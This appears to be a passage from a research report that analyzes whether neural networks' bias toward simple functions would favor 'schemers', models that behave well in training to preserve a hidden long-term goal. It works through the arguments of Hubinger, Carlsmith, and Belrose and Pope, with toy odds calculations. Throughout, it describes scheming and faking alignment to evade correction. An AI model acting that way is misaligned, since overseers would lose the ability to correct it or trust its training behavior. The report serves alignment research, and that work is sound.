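*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of their 2025 paper, also cites a theorem that requires no compression program. If the weights of a perceptron without a constant term are random, every possible number of ones in its output table is equally likely. Far fewer tables have two ones than have equal numbers of ones and zeros, so a table with two ones is on average far more probable than a balanced one. The networks also produced the balanced table 0101… much more often than the average balanced table.

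So the bias toward simple functions is a real finding, not a matter of definition. But these results, too, describe the trend over the whole range. The theorem about perceptrons gives the total probability of all tables with a given number of ones, but not how that probability is divided among them. The Lempel-Ziv measure is also too coarse to resolve small differences. For tables of 128 bits, its formula gives only multiples of 3.5, so a difference of 10 bits is less than three steps on the scale. Measures that correlate well across 128 bits can also rank two similar functions in opposite orders.

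### Fifty bits in which language?

Even a perfect measure of description length would depend on the language, since switching languages can change the length of a function's description by up to c bits, the length of a translator between them. If one function's description gets longer and another's gets shorter, the difference between them can change by up to 2c bits. A translator longer than 25 bits, about three characters of text, could in principle reverse a 50-bit advantage.

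*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. Inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps around at 19. In the training data, 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule "output equals input" fits, but so does x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, which sends 0 to 9 instead of 0. In a language where rules are straight lines by default, the first rule needs two coefficients, or 8.5 bits, and the second needs four, or 17 bits. In a language where rules begin with x³ − 4x² by default, the cubic takes 8.5 bits and the straight line takes 17. These counts leave out the marker for an exception to the default. The two cases are formally symmetric, even though the straight line seems obviously simpler to us.

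*Low complexity, low probability patterns* gives the usual argument that the choice of language matters mainly for short descriptions. But that argument doesn't cover the difference in length between two descriptions, which can be small even when both are long. Carlsmith raises the same worry, noting that discussions of simplicity often ignore the constant introduced by the choice of language, without showing that it is harmless in the case at hand.

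Ebtekar and colleagues propose choosing the description language by measuring descriptions relative to the information a learner already has. For example, a 28-character download command completely describes the text of *Hamlet* to a computer with internet access, while "Text of Hamlet" is enough for a reader who knows where to find a copy. At eight bits per character, the two descriptions differ by 112 bits, more than twice the 50-bit difference at issue for goals. The proposal makes the choice of language less arbitrary, but it also means that the number of bits saved depends on what the network has already learned.

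### What would have to be measured

To find the local slope, researchers would need to compare pairs of functions. They would fix a description language in advance and choose pairs whose description lengths differ by a known number of bits, say 10, 20 or 50, but which are alike in other respects, such as smoothness and the balance of zeros and ones. For many such pairs, they would then estimate the ratio of the simpler function's probability to the more complex one's. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, the base-2 logarithm of this ratio should grow by one for every bit of difference.

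Plain sampling can't measure a probability ratio as large as 2^50. To appear 100 times in 100 million draws, a function has to have a probability of about one in a million. If the prior follows the Zipf curve, a function 10 bits more probable than that is already among the dozen most probable of all. The random walks that Pakman and colleagues used can count weight settings much too rare to find by plain sampling, so they might work for small networks.

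Experimenters could instead train networks from different random starts and count how often they learn each of the two functions, which would agree on all the training inputs and disagree elsewhere. This method would also include any effect of gradient descent. A few thousand runs could measure ratios of up to roughly 2^10. A chain of functions, each 10 bits longer than the last, could then cover 50 bits.

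*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* comes close to such a measurement for sequences. The 2026 paper sorts 177,591 short programs into 3,945 classes that differ within the first 40 symbols, and compares the prior weights that different predictors implicitly give these classes. One reference system gave a weight of 0.10 to a standard method that ignores the complexity of patterns. By the theorem about pools of predictors, it could fall at most 3.32 bits behind that method, and it fell 3.316 bits behind. A neural network trained on samples from the same programs fell 112.4 bits behind, and the gap was still growing. If the network behaved like an average over predictors, its weight on that simple method would be below 2^(−112). So a network's implicit prior can differ from a prior based on program length by far more than 50 bits, at least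 for one predictor.

The scatter between pairs would matter as much as the average slope. Suppose that each added bit halves a function's probability on average, but that individual functions scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 10 bits. If the scatter follows a bell curve and is independent between functions, the simpler of two functions that differ by 10 bits is more probable about 76 percent of the time. With a difference of 50 bits, this rises to more than 99.9 percent. If the standard deviation were 50 bits instead, the simpler of two functions that differ by 50 bits would be more probable only about 76 percent of the time.

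## How much would a simpler goal be worth on each view?

The best-known argument that a simplicity bias favors schemers comes from *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022). It assumes training so demanding that any model that does well must fully understand what its developers want. Three kinds of model could then behave perfectly in training. One has the developers' goal itself. Another has a goal that refers to what the developers want, such as following their written instructions. The third is a schemer, whose goal is something else. Which of the three training produces therefore depends on the bias of the training process.

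Hubinger compares the description lengths of three kinds of model by dividing each into a picture of the world, a procedure for finding ways to reach a goal, and the goal itself. All three need the same picture of the world and roughly the same procedure, so only the length of the goal differs. A model with the developers' goal has to contain a full specification of it. A model whose goal refers to the developers' goal needs a reference that picks out the right thing in every case. A schemer can have any goal that concerns the long-term future, including the shortest one. Making the developers' goal more complex lengthens the first two descriptions but not the third, so Hubinger expects the schemer to be simplest once that goal is complex enough. The goal simplification is the number of bits by which a simpler goal shortens a model's description when the rest of the model stays the same.

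This argument relies on research about priors. Hubinger cites Mingard and colleagues, who found that trained networks resemble random networks that fit the same data, as evidence that the result of training depends more on simplicity than on the route taken. But Hubinger does not specify the size of the effect, and describes non-schemers as some number of bits "underwater". A modest change to training might make up for 10 bits, but 10,000 might require developers to rebuild their training methods.

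### How many bits a simpler goal could save

Carlsmith makes two estimates of how many parameters a simpler goal would save. The first is based on how many parameters a model needs to store a concept. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1 percent of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal takes a single parameter would save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model's capacity.

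But a schemer needs the concept of honesty anyway, because it has to understand what its training rewards. A simpler goal therefore saves only some of the extra parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into its goal. In the simplest picture, the goal is a pointer, a label that picks out one of the model's concepts. Carlsmith supposes that there are 2^50 concepts, about 10^15. An efficient system can label these using no more than 50 bits for an average concept. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, one twenty-billionth of the model's capacity. Carlsmith concludes that the difference is probably very small.

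The second estimate also weakens Hubinger's claim that the schemer's advantage grows with the complexity of the developers' goal, because a concept that takes a million parameters to store can still have a short label.

The saving could be well below 50 bits. In one of Carlsmith's illustrations, the model keeps its concepts in a numbered list. The developers' goal is number 12,634, and a goal that would motivate scheming is among the first 100. Writing 12,634 takes 14 bits and writing a number up to 100 takes at most 7, so the schemer saves at least 7 bits. If a model had only as many concepts as a large dictionary has words, about 500,000, no concept's number would need more than 19 bits.

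The saving could also be larger, because the limit of 50 bits applies to a single concept with a label of average length. A goal that combines 20 concepts, with conditions and exceptions, might need 20 pointers, or 1,000 bits in total.

### Fifty bits under each form of bias

Whether a twenty-billionth of a model's capacity is negligible depends on the form of the bias. Under an exponential bias, saving Δ bits multiplies the prior probability by 2^(αΔ), however long the rest of the description is. If each function's probability instead falls as a power of its description length K, as K^(−p), the same saving multiplies the probability by about 1 + pΔ/K, so its effect depends on how large the saving is relative to the whole description.

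The table gives the odds in favor of the simpler of two goals when the models are otherwise the same. The power law in the last row uses p = 10 and a model description of 10^12 bits.

| Form of the bias | 7 bits saved | 50 bits saved | A million bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, α = 1 | 128 | about 10^15 | about 10^301,030 |
| Exponential, α = 0.5 | 11 | about 3 × 10^7 | about 10^150,515 |
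| Exponential, α = 0.1 | 1.6 | 32 | about 10^30,103 |
| Tenth-power law | 1 + 7 × 10^(−11) | 1 + 5 × 10^(−10) | 1.00001 |

Carlsmith's comparison with a trillion parameters is right only for the last row. Under a power law, saving 50 bits would double the probability of a model of that size only if the power were about 14 billion. But a power law for individual functions is far too weak to explain generalization in overparameterized networks. If the power law describes the level mass instead, the odds are practically those for α = 1. Carlsmith's remark that the exact number of concepts hardly matters is true of the share of capacity, but at α = 1 the difference between 19 and 50 bits changes the odds by a factor of two billion.

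So anyone who explains generalization by an α near 1 can't dismiss a 50-bit difference just because it is a tiny share of the model. They could still argue that the average slope doesn't hold for differences this small, and nobody has measured whether it does.

The explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing for why training would favor simplicity gives another reason to look at the share of capacity. On this explanation, a simpler algorithm leaves parameters free for other uses, which improves performance. Suppose a language model's loss is 2 bits per token and falls as the tenth root of the number of parameters. Adding 50 parameters to a trillion would then lower the loss by 10^(−11) bits per token. Gradient descent could hardly respond to such a small difference, because it estimates the loss from small batches. An ideal learner that weighed all the evidence exactly could respond, because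 the difference adds up to about 155 bits over 15.5 trillion tokens. On this account, the value of 50 parameters depends on how closely training resembles such a learner, not on the exponent of the prior.

Most accounts of generalization that rely on the data give no figure. The two-part account of Marty and colleagues keeps α at 1, which gives odds of 10^15. The earlier rough calculation suggests that Kimi K2 has so much data that it needs an α of only about 0.03 to predict ordinary text, and at that value 50 bits multiply the odds by 2.8. But this is a minimum, and the model's actual bias could be much stronger. The preferences behind benign overfitting and kernel alignment don't convert into bits, and singular learning theory gives a figure only if someone estimates how precisely each goal fixes the weights.

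The accounts that rely on gradient descent are no more definite. If the prior had an exponent of 0.7 and training added 0.3, a goal that was 50 bits simpler would be favored by a factor of 3 × 10^10 under the prior alone and 10^15 after training. But nobody knows whether the small weights and wide margins that gradient descent favors go with shorter pointers.

Hubinger also considers the possibility that the outcome depends heavily on the route training takes. In that case, it matters how much each change to the model improves its performance. Hubinger still expects schemers, because a model that already wants gold coins needs only a small change to want them over the long term, and that change gives it a reason to do whatever training rewards. This argument doesn't involve α, so evidence about simplicity bias doesn't affect it.

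### Many scheming goals against one

The odds above compare two individual goals, but many goals can motivate scheming, and their probabilities add up. The toy calculation below is original to this report and takes the picture of pointers literally.

Let every string of up to 50 bits be a pointer to a different goal. There are then 2^k goals with pointers of k bits, and 2^50 with the longest pointers. One of the 50-bit goals is the developers' own. All the others motivate scheming, and every model does equally well in training. If a goal's probability is proportional to 2^(−αk), the odds in favor of a schemer are

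sum over k from 0 to 50 of 2^k × 2^(α(50−k))

The sum increases with the exponent α, from about 2 × 2^50 at α = 0 to 51 × 2^50 at α = 1, where each of the 51 terms is 2^50.

| Bias exponent α | Odds for the simplest scheming goal alone | Odds for all scheming goals together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^16 |
| 0.9 | 4 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^16 |
| 0.5 | 3 × 10^7 | 4 × 10^15 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 2 × 10^15 |
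| 0 | 1 | 2 × 10^15 |

Removing the bias eliminates the simplest goal's advantage, but it lowers the odds for schemers as a class by a factor of only about 25. In Hubinger's terms, non-schemers are at a disadvantage of between 51 and 56 bits whatever the exponent. As the bias weakens, complex goals become more probable relative to simple ones, and there are so many of them that they offset nearly all of the simplest goal's lost advantage. The simplicity argument then becomes a counting argument, which says that schemers are likely because there are so many goals they could have.

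Hubinger treats the two arguments as nearly the same, arguing that the simplest member of a class is a good stand-in for the whole class under a simplicity prior. In the toy calculation, this shortcut is off by a factor of 51 at α = 1, which is small on this scale, but by a factor of about 100 million at α = 0.5. Carlsmith warns against a related confusion, in which people call schemers simple when they mean only that schemers as a class are probable.

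The exponent also affects which goal a schemer would have. At α = 1, about half the probability is on goals with pointers of 25 bits or fewer. At α = 0.5, half is on goals with pointers of the two longest lengths, so the goal would be close to a random choice from everything the model has a concept of.

### Changing the assumptions

The calculation favors schemers in several ways. The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the resulting odds in favor of a schemer.

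| Change | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 |
| Only one goal in a million motivates scheming, and the rest do badly in training | 6 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^9 |
| The developers' goal has a 10-bit pointer | 52,000 | 4 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^15 |
| Scheming takes 60 bits of extra instructions | 0.05 | 4 × 10^6 | 2 × 10^15 |

Reducing the number of scheming goals lowers the odds of scheming by the same factor for every exponent α. Having several acceptable goals has a similar effect. If one goal in a thousand at every length led to good behavior for its own sake, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 in favor of scheming for any α, because the simplicity bias would affect both kinds of goal equally.

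The other two changes instead make a strong simplicity bias count against schemers. With a 10-bit pointer for the developers' goal, the odds are more than ten orders of magnitude lower at α = 1 than without a bias. Whether real goals are this simple depends on what developers train for. Carlsmith points out that the intended goal may be something like "get gold coins", which is much simpler than human values as a whole. He also cites other work in which Hubinger and colleagues judge "minimize next-token prediction error" to be about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. This is one reason Hubinger worries less about schemers arising while a model learns only to predict text.

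Carlsmith and Hubinger disagree about the extra instructions. Among arguments that look only at the finished model, Carlsmith's main one against expecting schemers is that they have to do additional reasoning. A schemer has to work out that good behavior in training serves its goal, and when to stop behaving well. Hubinger agrees that this takes more computation but denies that it lengthens the model's description. He argues that a model that already has a picture of the world and a planning procedure can work out what training rewards each time it runs, so its weights needn't contain the answer. Carlsmith replies that in models less neatly divided into parts, the extra reasoning might need its own parameters.

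At α = 1, the odds are even when scheming requires an extra 56 bits, the size of seven characters of ordinary text. The break-even point rises to 104 bits at α = 0.5 and about 511 at α = 0.1. The simplicity argument is therefore fragile under a strong bias, since a few dozen overlooked bits could reverse it.

Training may also penalize the extra computation directly, by favoring fast algorithms. Hubinger doubts this would help much. In one translation experiment, the smallest networks that could fit the training data had the worst test performance. Hubinger takes this as evidence that models generalize badly when training strongly favors using little computation.

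### Would the same counting predict overfitting?

When α is 0, the toy calculation just counts goals. Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize, because many more of the functions that fit the training data fail on other data than succeed on it.

In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers after training on 992 pairs. With 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. The researchers' software could not compute the share of functions fitting the training pairs that also get at least half of the other pairs right, because it was too small. That share is roughly one in 10^185,000,000, yet networks do learn to add.

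Belrose and Pope argue that both arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no known reason to favor one. The results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives every event a 50 percent chance. Belrose and Pope reject the principle and suggest a probability of perhaps 0.1 percent that scheming arises spontaneously in future AI systems.

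Belrose and Pope also reject the version of the argument that appeals to simplicity. If "simple" is defined by a code fitted to the prior, then calling schemers simple assumes that they are likely. If it refers to the biases of neural networks, they think these count against scheming. One reason is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change slowly with their inputs, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle cues. But addition modulo 27 shows that we can infer little about description length from this tendency.

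They also offer a parody of the simplicity argument, in which simplicity favors overfitting because an overfitting network could compute something very simple, such as a constant, outside the training set. The parody fails because the function also has to get the training examples right. Take the seven-bit domain with 64 training labels, half of them ones. A function that reproduces those labels and outputs zero everywhere else has to specify the positions of about 32 ones among 128 inputs. This takes about 100 bits if no short rule, combined with the choice of training inputs, describes those positions. A 20-bit rule that fits all the labels is then about 2^80 times as probable at α = 1.

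The counting parody is stronger. In the online discussion of the essay, Hubinger replied that one should count the ways of implementing a function, such as programs or settings of the weights, rather than the functions themselves. If some points lie on a line, only one function continues the line, and a huge number do something else. But a short program for the line can be padded with irrelevant text in many ways, so a great many programs of a fixed size compute it. A program that memorizes the points leaves less room for padding, so fewer programs of that size do so. Counting programs therefore predicts that the learner will continue the line, and Hubinger argued that any acceptable way of counting has to predict generalization.

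The essay's side replied that its point had always been that function counting fails. It argued that training searches through the weights of a network with a fixed size and running time, not through programs of every length. The claim that more weight settings correspond to schemers than to non-schemers is empirical and could easily be false. One could examine it with the prior of an infinitely wide network, but nobody had done so. A calculation that sets the probability of each possibility using the actual distribution of initial weights no longer relies on indifference, so on this view it is hardly a counting argument. Hubinger was willing to count settings of a network's weights, but conceded that researchers don't understand them well enough to do it effectively.

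Hubinger is right that a properly weighted count doesn't predict overfitting. At α = 1, a short target outweighs the wrong functions after a modest number of labels, but only because each label eliminates half of the wrong functions that remain. Labels don't eliminate any schemers, since every schemer gives the right answers in training. In the toy calculation, the developers' goal starts 56 bits behind the schemers at α = 1, and the labels don't narrow that gap. The same prior can therefore make networks generalize and still favor schemers.

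The argument thus depends on the assumption that all those goals lead to perfect behavior in training. When goals lead to different behavior, a small amount of data can separate them. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the network learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to correct this. That network was far too limited to scheme. A schemer would have collected the coin wherever it was, so moving the coin would not have separated its goal from the intended one.

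Belrose and Pope are right that a weighted count needs weights, and nobody has measured them for goals. Their example shows that α isn't 0 for functions, which rules out equal weights there, but it doesn't show which goals have more weight. Carlsmith made a similar point in reply: generalization is evidence that training is biased toward some kind of model, but schemers may or may not be of that kind. The obvious candidate is simple models, so the answer depends again on the simplicity argument.

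The dispute was ongoing in May 2026, when *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* set out the general form of counting arguments: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X, "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". Most of the disagreement is about what could count as such a reason.

### Does the bias apply to goals at all?

A simplicity bias helps networks predict because patterns in the world tend to be simple. Carlsmith points out that this reason doesn't carry over to goals. There is a true rule for adding numbers, and a learner biased toward simple rules is more likely to find it. But unless some goals are objectively correct, there is no true goal for a simplicity prior to help find. Favoring simple goals in training would be like preferring a simpler morality while believing there are no moral facts, out of a habit that is useful elsewhere.

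How much a simpler goal is worth depends on where the simplicity bias comes from. If the bias arises because random weights more often compute simple functions, it doesn't depend on whether those functions are useful, and there is no obvious reason it wouldn't also apply to the part of the network that holds the goal. If it comes from features the network learned because they predict the data well, it may be specific to the patterns in that data. If developers train a model further after it has learned to predict text, its concepts, and how easily each can become a goal, come from the earlier training rather than from random weights.

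Belrose and Pope go further and doubt that a model has a separate goal with a measurable length. They expect networks to learn many rules of behavior that apply in different contexts, and they regard a goal as an observer's summary of that behavior. On this view, the network has no pointer length, so neither the 50 bits nor the toy calculation applies. Carlsmith replied that people do have explicit goals that explain what they do, as when someone buys a plane ticket to get to New York, and that capable models may be goal-directed in the same way.

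If training favored simplicity very strongly and the path it took didn't matter, it should produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal, whether or not that goal had come up in training. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximize hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this, and notes that people who expect schemers usually imagine goals closer to the training task, such as having gold things forever.

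If concepts important in training are easier to turn into goals, the hydrogen prediction can be avoided, but the pointers to the developers' goal and the reward would also get shorter, since these are among the most important concepts in training. In the toy calculation, shortening the pointer to the developers' goal from 50 bits to 10 lowers the odds for schemers by a factor of a trillion at α = 1 and about a million at α = 0.5, but has no effect at α = 0. A strong simplicity bias therefore helps developers if training makes the intended goal easy to point to.

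A strong simplicity bias could also remove the motive for scheming. A schemer behaves well in training so that its goal will survive and guide its actions later. Carlsmith observes that if gradient descent keeps replacing goals with simpler ones even in a model that behaves perfectly, a model whose goal isn't already the simplest may have nothing to gain by scheming.
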